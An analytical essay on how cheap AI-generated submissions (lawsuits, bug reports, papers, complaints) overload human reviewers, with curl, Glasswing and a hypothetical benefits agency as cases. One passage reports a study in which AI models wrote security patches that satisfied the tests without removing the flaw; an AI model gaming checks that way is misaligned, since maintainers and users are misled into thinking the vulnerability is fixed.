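In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the rich and powerful have always paid others to write for them, and that it is good for everyone to have this help. They object to lobbyists who use AI to write many letters and pass them off as the views of separate citizens. The distinction is sound, but readers can't tell the two uses apart from the text, because an honest letter and a fake one may come from the same chatbot.

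Federal courts offer some evidence that people without lawyers benefit. Settlements in their cases that ended within six months rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter. A settlement often means the plaintiff got something, and few of these people would have won in court, since outright wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law's reply to Shah and Levy argues that it is wrong to describe these plaintiffs as a burden when AI is the only legal help they can afford.

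AI can also give bad legal help. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide about filings that contained AI-fabricated material, most of them from people without a lawyer. AI can produce arguments that damage a person's case, which are harder to spot than an invented citation. People who file on their own pay $405 to bring a federal lawsuit, and because of such errors they may lose a claim that a lawyer could have won.

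Companies with plenty of lawyers can also use AI to file cheaply. Georgetown Law's reply cites evidence that corporate filers in state courts use AI for debt collection, where a handful of companies bring most of the predatory cases and count on winning by default. A flood of these cases harms people who never answer, as Robodebt did, and a court that looked only at contested cases would miss most of that harm.

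A longer queue also hurts people with strong claims. A chatbot makes it easier for someone who was unfairly dismissed to complain, but that person may wait until 2029 for a hearing, behind complaints that nobody would have made when writing one took an evening.

The balance depends partly on how many mistakes the institution has made. When the invented agency demanded money from everyone in its unopened files, only 2% of the 44,400 wronged people appealed. Suppose chatbots that explain the letter and draft the appeal raise that to 20%. The appeals office would then receive 8,880 appeals from wronged people. Reviewing them would take about 35,500 hours, more than all the reviewers work in a year, and about 12% of the agency's demands would be overturned instead of 1.2%. Sending fewer wrong demands would be the cheapest way to reduce these appeals, even if the agency called them flooding.

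## When the findings are correct and still too many

More accurate tools would remove many of the wrong flags in the earlier examples, but not necessarily the overload. Even a perfect screener would have given the invented agency's reviewers nearly three times as much work as they could do. Software security is a real example. AI tools that search for flaws became much more accurate in 2026, and the people who deal with the findings got more work.

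A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to steal data. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm it is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who look after its code. The maintainers check the report, write a fix and release a new version. Users then have to install that version, which large organisations often test first.

AI has made finding possible flaws cheap. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and checking each one for 30 minutes would cost $128,000. That is about nine cents to find a possible flaw and $36 to check it. The company may well have picked a striking case, but even at a tenth of that price, checking a finding would cost about 40 times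 as much as producing it.

### Invented flaws in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. The project used to pay a bounty to people who reported genuine flaws. Once chatbots had made reports almost effortless to write, people submitted ones with hardly any chance of earning the bounty. In one example from Stenberg's slides, the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the crash never happened and the reporter's debugging session was made up, but a maintainer still had to look through the code to establish that.

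LWN, a free software news site, reports that the curl project began requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. On 1 February 2026 curl ended the bounty.

The reports that arrived from March onwards were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share that turned out to be security flaws at 15 to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, before invented reports became a problem. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk, but AI models were also improving quickly, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

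### Why accurate reports take longer

In April, curl was getting reports at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). About the same share of reports was correct as in 2024, so the extra load came from volume, not error. In October, the project had several days with about ten new reports each, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026).

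Each report takes the maintainers hours or days. They have to work out whether the problem is real, whether an attacker could use it and when it entered the code. If it is a security flaw, they also write a public advisory. Good reports take longer than bad ones, which maintainers can dismiss quickly if, for example, they describe a function that doesn't exist. AI-written reports also tend to be hundreds of lines long.

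Stenberg, who has worked full-time on curl since 2019, was working more in May than ever and worried about the health of the team. Companies that buy support contracts pay for some of these hours. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Volunteers who maintain a program do the extra work in their spare time, even if large companies build their products on it.

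In late October curl joined a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one e-mail. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers found five minor security flaws and 36 ordinary bugs, which don't help an attacker. Three of the reports weren't bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

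91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified what they claimed to. Michigan's MiDAS made a similar mistake when it treated overpayments as fraud. The consequences for curl were far milder, because relabelling a report as an ordinary bug takes time but harms nobody. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a flaw, which lowered the 11% figure.

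People often advise Stenberg to ignore reports that come from AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answers that this would leave real flaws in place, and that some curl developers have customers who pay for secure releases. The project can't dismiss all the minor flaws either. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that if curl refused to list a real flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws, someone could appeal and get it listed anyway.

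Since 26 October curl has handled all but the most serious reports in public, so that more people can help assess them. Attackers can read them too, which gives them a little longer to exploit a flaw before the fix comes out. The maintainers accepted this risk because they couldn't keep up with the reports in private.

### 100,000 flaws on record

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

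Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, has the best public figures on what happens to flaws after AI finds them. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and reports some of its own findings to free software projects. By 2 November, Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down these figures.

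| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Valid, not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Only about 4% of the 5,276 valid findings were marked as fixed. From 8 September to 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the record "a staggering failure".

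The ledger misses many fixes, so that verdict is too harsh. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE entries to the company, about twice the number marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without the fixes appearing in the ledger. The curl project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in its batch within two weeks. Still, missing entries probably do not explain all of a gap this large.

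Part of the delay arose before any maintainer saw a report. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months and checked about 6,000 by hand, so new findings were arriving nearly five times as fast as its staff could check them. In response, it launched the service that curl joined, which sends findings straight to projects that ask for them and leaves the checking to the maintainers. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once.

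This cleared Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the work to people with even less spare time. The projects agreed to it, and Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found and reported the same 45 problems. But most of them were trivial, so he may reconsider taking part.

### Who benefits when AI finds a flaw first

Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that people find. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, and that share hardly changed as the number of flaws found doubled. Only two of the 442 flaws traced to Anthropic had been exploited by November. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who concludes that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

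Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited grows with the total. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google's researchers, who count exploited flaws more narrowly, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate.

The low share of flaws that are ever exploited also gives a security team a base rate problem, even when every reported flaw is real. Suppose a tool that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit catches 90% of those and wrongly picks 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 flaws it would pick about 6,200, and only one in five of them would ever be exploited. In the benefits agency this precision was disastrous because each wrong flag put an innocent person under suspicion. Here a wrong pick only means that someone installs a useful fix sooner than necessary, and the team can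 fix 90% of the flaws that would be exploited by fixing about 6% of the total.

The strongest argument for searching as hard as possible is that the flaws already exist. Once maintainers fix a flaw and people install the fix, attackers can't use it, however good their AI becomes. curl had no flaws that it rated as highly severe between October 2023 and May 2026, and then Anthropic found and reported one. *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026 gives this as the reason curl joined the scanning service.

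How much this helps depends on the later stages. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each month of discovering a certain flaw independently. If maintainers fix it within a month and users install the fix at once, the risk that attackers find it first is 2%. If the report waits in a backlog for a year, the risk is about 22%. Users would have run the same risk if nobody had reported the flaw, so the delay misses a chance to protect them but adds no danger as long as the report stays secret.

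Publishing a fix adds danger because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Google's researchers think attackers may increasingly use AI for this. If publication raises the monthly risk from 2% to 20%, a user who takes three months to install the fix faces a 49% risk, more than twice the risk of leaving the flaw in the backlog for a year. Fixing flaws faster than users can install the fixes could therefore leave slow users worse off for a while.

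### Installing 1,400 fixes in a month

Microsoft has come closest to showing what happens when finding and fixing flaws both speed up. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that the company issued fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft credits large language models with finding many of the flaws, and Krebs presumes that AI also helped to write the fixes.

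Companies that run Microsoft's software often have to test its updates before installing them, because a fix can break other programs. The more fixes arrive, the more of them will cause trouble, even if their quality stays the same. Suppose a company installs every fix, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure there. With 100 fixes a month, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 1,400 fixes it is about 75%. Testing lowers this risk, but the company has the same number of testers as before. By October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, and only 26 of them had been added to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Rushing to install every fix would therefore add a lot of risk for little protection.

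After a run of outages in November, many people suspected that hurried fixes were to blame. A fault disrupted Microsoft's e-mail and office software around the world on 11 November. Two days later a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the United States for more than four hours, and on 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. The Vindicator's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. It also describes companies racing to repair flaws that AI has found, and these rushed repairs can themselves cause failures.

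*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed such repairs in speaking to Congress. An unnamed congressional official said they were pushing through "more than the system was designed for". Crosscheck judged the claim unproven in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations.

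Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, later blamed the banking glitches on security repairs prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A bank would rather admit to this than to poor maintenance, but Moynihan did say it publicly. The explanation is plausible for some of the banks and weak for the grounded flights. Whether it applies to Microsoft's outage is unclear. The company traced the outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. Testing is meant to catch such defects, but the failure doesn't show that AI prompted the fix.

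### Can AI write the fixes as well?

If AI could write reliable fixes, maintainers could clear their backlogs faster. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password, tested how well two AI models from mid-2026 repaired six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the repairs closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed only some of the openings, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws can't show how AI does on easy ones, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. But a fix that passes the tests and leaves the flaw in place is especially harmful, because people stop looking for the flaw.

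At curl even perfect fixes would save little time, because writing the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have understood the problem. Some of the fixes that came with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write one. Volunteers, many of them using AI, now help write fixes. By 21 November 2026 curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record. *Daniel's week* of that date welcomes this but notes that Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's changes. The project received only eight vulnerability reports that week, none of them a real flaw. The number of reports may be falling, though one week isn't much evidence.

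Faster fixing also creates rework. As soon as curl announces its fixes, researchers run AI tools on the new code to look for mistakes and for similar flaws nearby. This makes the program safer, and it means the maintainers get another round of reports.

Releasing a version has also become more work. For the release due on 9 December, curl had 19 flaws to document and was copying 43 fixes into three older versions it still supports, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026. When Anthropic sent another 25 minor findings that week, the maintainers put them off until after the release.

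Stenberg expects users will take even longer to install the fixes than maintainers take to write them. A company with a security team can at least decide which updates to install first. Most people who own a television or kitchen appliance with curl inside don't know it's there, and can only wait for the manufacturer to send an update.

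## Ways to protect the later stages

A benefits agency can reduce the workload its own screening tool creates for reviewers by flagging fewer people, without turning anybody away. Protecting staff from a surge of outside submissions, like the one the curl maintainers faced, is harder because most ways of reducing the surge also keep out some people with a good case.

### Setting the flag cut-off from the reviewers' hours

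Screening systems usually give each file a risk score, and someone chooses the score above which the system raises a flag. The agency can choose this cut-off by working backwards from the hours its reviewers have:

flags per year = target utilisation × hours available ÷ hours per review

If the invented agency sets a target of 80% to keep waits short, it can raise 0.8 × 25,000 ÷ 4 = 5,000 flags, as many as before it bought the AI. If those flags come from the riskiest 50,000 files, where 56% of flags are right, it finds about 2,800 overpaid people. Staff found 3,000 by hand, so the AI has saved money on screening without improving the results.

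The same reviewers can find more overpayments if the agency filters the flags before applying the cut-off. Suppose it first runs the payroll check described earlier, which keeps 90% of the right flags and removes 80% of the wrong ones. Its 5,000 strongest flags would then include about 4,100 overpaid people and 900 who were paid correctly, down from 2,000 under the old system.

About 15,900 overpaid people would still go unnoticed. Of the flags just below the cut-off, 77% would be correct, so a $160 review would recover $770 on average. Reviewing all the remaining flags from the riskiest 250,000 files would take about 33,000 more staff hours a year. That would more than double the team and cost $1.3 million, but find about $5.1 million in overpayments. The agency should therefore match the cut-off to the staff it has now, hire more, and loosen the cut-off as new reviewers start.

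### How governments have responded to surges

An agency can't set a cut-off for complaints and applications that other people send. Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 flooding cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 25% of all cases, made submitting harder in 17% and redesigned the service in 15%. Most of these responses were small. Brazil worked on detecting AI-generated medical certificates, and British planners used AI to analyse opinions in many public comments. Japan used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Nobody has measured how well these responses worked, though fees and access limits contained earlier surges.

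Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to fall back on friction because it is the only response quick enough once a surge has begun. An office that already takes payments can raise its fee almost at once, and an office with a website can close it, while redesigning a service can take years.

Governments can also make applying less worthwhile by cutting benefits, narrowing eligibility or fining people whose applications fail. This works no matter how good AI becomes at filling in forms, though cutting benefits usually requires a vote.

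The table compares the main options using the invented agency's complaints. AI had cut the cost of complaining from $100 to $5, so 14,000 people complained. Staff spent an hour on each complaint and upheld 2,200. The table assumes that an AI sorting tool closes, without anyone reading them, 80% of the complaints that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed.

| Response | Complaints staff read | Staff hours | Complaints upheld |
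|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough staff to read everything | 14,000 | 14,000 | 2,200 |
| Allow one complaint per person | 14,000 | 14,000 | 2,200 |
| Charge $10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,700 |
| Accept complaints only in person, at $60 in time and travel | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Use a form that cuts the work to 20 minutes | 14,000 | 4,700 | 2,200 |
| Let AI sort the complaints first | 4,340 | 4,340 | 1,980 |

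Hiring would cost $560,000 at $40 an hour, more than the $440,000 that successful complainants receive. The fee cuts the work by 71% but leaves 500 wronged people without redress. The agency could refund the fee to anyone whose complaint succeeds and still deter the same 10,000 people, since someone with a 5% chance of success would expect to lose the fee.

The short form excludes nobody, though it may leave out the detail that matters. An agency that already holds the data can do without a form, as many states did when they renewed Medicaid automatically. The sorting tool does better than the fee for about the same number of hours, but 220 people with valid complaints get a refusal that nobody has checked. With a higher error rate, the tool could easily be worse than the fee.

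### Whom friction keeps out

The table treats everyone as equally able to pay, which makes the fee look better than it is. Someone with $6 left until payday can't pay $10, however strong their complaint. Many countries prohibit charging people to apply for welfare. Requiring people to come in person is hardest on those who are disabled, live far away or lose pay for each hour off work.

Longer forms and puzzles that test whether a visitor is human used to slightly discourage almost everyone. AI can now complete much of this work, so the burden falls mainly on people who don't have AI or can't use it.

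Academic publishers have recently tried both caps and fees. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several examples. On 1 October arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced a yearly quota after its submissions tripled in a year. *California Management Review* found that its caps weren't enough and added a fee.

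Lawford compares a cap with a fee that leaves reviewers the same amount of work. Suppose each researcher has eight papers of varying quality, and reviewers have time for an average of two per researcher. Under a cap, all researchers send their best two. Under a fee, they send every paper that seems worth the fee. If the fee is an equal burden on everyone, reviewers get slightly better papers than under the cap, because someone with four excellent papers can send all four.

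Suppose the fee weighs twice as heavily on half the researchers, perhaps because their universities don't pay it. To keep the total the same, the journal has to set the fee so high that this half sends nothing, while the others send an average of four papers each. The average paper is then worse than under the cap. The more papers AI helps people write, the higher the fee has to be.

Submission caps work well only if people know which of their own work is best. Authors at one computer science conference typically put their chance of acceptance at 70%, when the actual chance was about 25%. But at another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. So researchers seem to be overconfident but good at comparing their own papers.

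A per-person cap doesn't reduce the volume when 14,000 people complain once each, and most flooding cases seem to involve ordinary people rather than heavy senders. A cap also needs identity checks, since people can otherwise open another account, as banned users did at curl. Digital identity systems can help honest applicants too, by filling in details the government already has, but they may shut out people without the right documents.

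A fee can also move work to another institution. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 economics journals charge authors to submit a paper, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. An author who avoids an expensive journal may send the paper to a cheaper one, where other people have to review it. In Fourie's model, total reviewing work falls only if authors give up, try fewer journals or choose ones that ask for fewer reports. If a complaints office charged a fee, people could take their complaints to an ombudsman or a court instead.

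Penalties can target only careless senders. arXiv will ban researchers for a year if they submit papers they evidently haven't read, according to The Next Web. A section chair has to confirm each ban and authors can appeal, so the penalty takes up moderators' time.

### Why postage for e-mail did not take hold

Dwork and Naor, one of whom had returned from a short holiday to 241 messages, proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) that the sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for every message, an idea now called proof of work. The puzzles were meant to add friction while placing almost no burden on honest people.

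Email systems could require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle would depend on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a spammer couldn't reuse a solution. It might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but sending a million messages would keep a computer busy for almost four months. People could exempt friends and mailing lists they had joined, and approved bulk mailers could pay for a shortcut.

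In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spam. If spammers could charge a tenth of a cent per message, spamming would be profitable unless each machine sent fewer than 2,000 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes about 43 seconds. But spammers also used hijacked computers, as the Storm network later did, and paid nothing for the computing. If they controlled a million such machines, keeping spam to 1% of genuine mail would require a limit of 250 messages a day per machine and a puzzle that takes almost six minutes.

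The average computer sent only about 60 genuine messages a day, so it would have had time to solve a six-minute puzzle for each one. However, many people switched on their computers and sent a batch of mail within an hour. Records from a large British internet provider suggested that the puzzle would get in the way of about 13% of genuine senders. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

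Adoption was another obstacle. Adam Back, who had independently invented a similar system called hashcash, decided against requiring it because anyone who insisted on a solved puzzle would have rejected mail from everybody who hadn't installed the software. Instead, he used the puzzles to help genuine mail get past spam filters.

Proof of work, which requires a sender's computer to do a calculation before sending each message, burdened legitimate senders more than the worst ones, because the worst ones had the most computing power. An office that tries to slow AI-written submissions with tasks a computer can do will have the same problem.

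### When AI shortens the queue

*Certification under Cheap Generation* derives its condition for AI to shorten review from a simple queue. If a journal's reviewers can handle μ papers a month and M papers reach them, the average paper spends 1/(μ − M) months in review. Adding AI shortens that time only if

extra papers reviewers can handle + papers the AI removes > extra papers that get past the AI

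Suppose reviewers can handle 100 papers a month and 90 reach them, 20 of which contain serious errors. The average paper spends three days in review. The journal then buys AI that cuts the time per paper by a tenth, so the reviewers can handle 111. The AI also catches half of the flawed papers before they reach reviewers, which removes ten. The journal can now take up to 21 extra papers before the average time in review rises above three days. If easier writing brings in 25 more papers that are sound but trivial, that average rises to five days.

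An office should find out what kind of case is increasing before it buys a tool. Software that spots incomplete forms won't help if the extra forms are complete. *Certification under Cheap Generation* assumes an AI error check that is instant and never rejects a sound paper, which favours AI. But when submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after ChatGPT's release, editors seem to have rejected many of the extra papers because they contributed little, not because they contained errors.

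Shorter queues can also attract more work. Fourie treats waiting as a deterrent to submitting, so a journal that speeds up its decisions would encourage more submissions.

Recruiting more reviewers may not solve the problem either. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models peer review with a variable number of reviewers. In the model, once AI has made research easy enough, further AI progress leaves reviewing capacity and the amount of verified knowledge the same or lower, even if the editor uses reviewers' time as well as possible.

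### How much time submission limits might buy

*Flow-by-Flow* compares hiring more staff with limiting incoming work at institutions such as patent offices and journals. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. The calculation assumes that growth continues, so it fits a patent office better than a benefits agency with a limited number of claimants.

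*Flow-by-Flow* proposes combining a limit per identified person with a score for how much work each submission is likely to cause. The score counts things that require no judgment, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references, and compares each with the usual number. An application with twice the usual claims and three times the usual pages scores 6. Above a certain score, applicants have to spend some of their own time before their application joins the queue, such as by waiting in an office that checks their identity. The paper uses the waiting only to prove that such a system is possible, and doesn't recommend it.

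A simulation tested this combination against hiring and training alone, using 100,000 random draws from these ranges.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting workload, as a share of capacity | 10–50% |
| Yearly growth in submissions | 10–27% |
| Yearly growth in work per submission | 10–40% |
| Capacity added each year by hiring and training alone | 10–20% of the starting level |
| Capacity added each year if the office also runs the limit and score | 2–8% of the starting level |
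| Submissions allowed under the limit | Up to twice the starting number |
| Work the score removes at first | 50–95% |
| Years until the score stops working | 5–50 |

In the median draw, the workload first exceeded capacity in year 5 with hiring alone and in year 8 with the limit and score. The median gain was three years, and the combination lasted longer than hiring alone in 91% of draws. These figures depend on the ranges, and nobody has tried the score, so there is no data on how well it would work or for how long.

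If applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, the combination no longer beats hiring in most draws. They might learn much faster, because AI can rewrite an application to fit almost any limit. When the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

The limit on submissions is the more dependable of the two measures. If work per submission didn't grow, the limit would keep the workload within capacity for all 30 years of the simulation. But the simulation leaves out the fact that people allowed fewer submissions will probably put more into each one. Even with both measures, half of all demand exceeds capacity by year 10 in the median draw, compared with 82% with hiring alone.

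A score like this would work badly for a benefits agency, because people with the most complicated lives often have the longest applications and would have to wait the longest.

### Where the last human check would be

If AI screened, reviewed and decided every case, the agency would have no reviewers to overload. Laws in many countries restrict decisions made without a person, but if the invented agency could make them, an AI reviewer that got 95% of the 67,000 flagged cases right would wrongly demand money from about 2,450 people. That is far fewer than the 44,400 people who got wrong demands when the agency demanded money from everyone with an unopened file. If a fifth of the 2,450 appealed, handling their appeals would take less than 2,000 hours.

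This works only if the AI reviewer makes different mistakes from the screener. If the two systems shared a faulty method, as Michigan's investigators and computer did, the reviewer might confirm half of the 49,000 wrong flags and send out 24,500 wrong demands. If a fifth of those people appealed, staff would need nearly 20,000 hours to hear the appeals, about as many as the whole review team used to work, and no person would look at the other four fifths of the demands.

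If an agency automated its reviews, the last human check would be in the appeals office, or in court if it automated appeals as well. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that as long as the law holds a person responsible, any chain of AI checking AI ends with a person, whose time is limited. Better accuracy doesn't necessarily offset the higher volume. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

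Courts can't easily cap the number of filings, because access to a court is a right. They do limit the length of appeal briefs, and some require people with a record of abusive lawsuits to get a judge's permission before filing another without a lawyer, though deciding whether to grant permission also takes a judge's time. Judges could use AI to draft decisions, but unchecked drafts would add errors at the stage that is supposed to correct them.

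The agency could put a person earlier in the process by asking former reviewers to check a random sample of demands. The same remedy applies to demands sent without anyone opening the file. In the example with the shared fault, about 59% of the sampled demands would be wrong if the AI also confirmed 95% of the correct flags.

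## How to estimate the effect before deployment

The hypothetical agency learned that its reviewers couldn't keep up only after it had bought the AI system. It could have predicted this, because it already knew how many hours its staff had and how long each case took them. It lacked only the system's error rates, which it could have measured in a cheap test.

### The agency's forecast, step by step

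The agency should start by listing every stage, including those the new tool doesn't touch, and noting the hours available at each and what happens to cases nobody gets to. Suppose a decision takes 15 minutes, an appeal takes four hours, and one in ten of the 3,000 people who have to repay money appeals.

| Stage | Hours available a year | Hours used now | Utilisation | If nobody gets to the case |
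|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 25,000 | 20,000 | 80% | Payments continue |
| Decision | 2,000 | 1,250 | 63% | Payments continue |
| Appeal | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | The person still has to pay |

Review has room for 25% more cases, decisions for 60% and appeals for 67%, so review will run out of hours first. Before they buy anything, managers should decide what the software will do with flags nobody has opened (the last column). Otherwise, the supplier's settings will apply.

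The agency then needs to estimate how common overpayment is in the files staff didn't read. Because reading a file cost $20, staff skipped the 950,000 that looked less risky. The agency could fully review 1,000 of these chosen at random, which would take 4,000 of the reviewers' 5,000 spare hours. It would find about 18 overpaid people, though by chance it could easily find as few as 10 or as many as 26. That would put the base rate in the unread files between 1% and 2.6%. This rough estimate is enough to show that overpayment is much less common in these files than in the ones staff picked, where more than 6% of people were overpaid.

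A single elasticity would make the volume forecast look more precise than it is, because estimates from real markets run from about 0.05 to above 1. When the cost per file falls 400-fold, the agency still screens 50,000 files at an elasticity of 0, but 250,000 at 0.27 and all 1,000,000 at 0.5. Higher elasticities don't raise the total unless the agency screens people more than once a year. It also helps to ask the manager who will run the system how many files they would screen at five cents each.

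The next step is to convert each volume into flags and review hours. If the agency screens the riskiest 250,000 files, the system correctly flags 10,200 people and incorrectly flags 11,930. Those 22,130 reviews would take 88,500 hours. Reviewers can open 6,250 of the flagged files, which leaves 15,880 unopened.

The effect on later stages depends on what the agency does by default with unopened files. If it continues payments, the review backlog limits their load, because decision-makers and appeals officers only see cases that reviewers have finished. If it instead demands money from everyone in those files, about 8,600 people get a wrong demand, and their appeals bypass the reviewers and go to the appeals office. That office has 800 spare hours. If 2% of the 8,600 appeal, the appeals take about 700 hours, and if chatbots help 20% of them to appeal, they take 6,800.

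The agency can now set its cut-off to target 5,000 flags a year, which keeps waits short, with a limit of 6,250.

The agency also needs a rule for stopping if the forecast is wrong. For example, it could pause new flags whenever more than 480 files are waiting, which is four weeks' work, or whenever fewer than 40% of the last 200 reviews found an overpayment. If the agency screened everyone, the backlog would reach 480 within three working days. If it screened 250,000 files, the backlog would reach 480 in the second week, but precision would be 46%, too high to trigger the rule. Someone other than the person who promised the savings should apply the rule.

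| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files screened | 50,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Elasticity | 0 | 0.27 | 0.5 or more |
| Flags | 5,330 | 22,130 | 67,000 |
| Precision | 56% | 46% | 27% |
| Hours of review needed (25,000 available) | 21,300 | 88,500 | 268,000 |
| Files unopened after a year | 0 | 15,880 | 60,750 |
| Overpaid people that reviewers find, opening files at random | 3,000 | 2,900 | 1,700 |
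| Wrong demands, if the agency demands money from unopened files | 0 | 8,600 | 44,400 |
| Hours of extra appeals, if 2% to 20% of those people appeal | 0 | 700–6,800 | 3,600–35,500 |

The agency has enough staff only for the low case. The middle case is three and a half times what they can handle, so the agency can tell from even a rough estimate of the elasticity that it must limit the number of flags or hire more staff.

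### Why a successful pilot can mislead

Most organisations try a new system on a small scale first. Suppose the agency runs its AI on 2,000 random files for three months. The system flags about 134 people, 36 of them correctly, and the reviews take 536 of the 1,250 hours the reviewers have to spare in that time. The agency could truthfully report that the system caught 90% of overpaid people and that reviewers coped well. But it would learn nothing about the queue, because the pilot never filled the reviewers' hours.

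Bartolucci and Vivo compare an office to a road, where traffic flows smoothly until there are too many cars and the average speed collapses. A study of an office with few cases will therefore miss the slowdown that comes with higher volume. They recommend reporting how much the time per case varies as well as the average, and including rework that comes back later. A three-month pilot may miss some of that rework because it ends before the first appeals arrive.

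A pilot can also give a misleading accuracy figure. If the agency tested the system on files its staff had already picked as risky, 56% of flags would be right, twice the share across all recipients. A pilot only tests the process it uses. HMRC checked payroll records before stopping payments in its child benefit pilot, but not in the full scheme.

A small trial can even make a useful tool look useless. Suppose the reviewers receive 6,600 flags a year, which need 26,400 hours, and try an AI assistant that cuts the average review from 4 hours to 3.4, rework included. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if a large enough share of its cases goes through the tool. From their formula for utilisation, that share x has to satisfy

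x > (λm_H − C) / (λ(m_H − m_A))

where λ is the number of cases a year, m_H and m_A are the hours per case by hand and with AI, and C is the hours available. Here x must exceed 1,400/3,960, or about 35%. If reviewers used the assistant for one case in five, the backlog would go on growing, and managers might conclude that it didn't help. Used for every case, it would bring the team down to 90% utilisation.

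### Tests that put load on the next stage

The agency can run the system on every file and record whom it would flag without acting on the results. This costs $50,000 and gives the exact number of flags, 67,000. Reviewers could then check 300 of the flags in 1,200 hours, which would put the precision between about 22% and 32%. Only people whose flags are sampled would notice anything.

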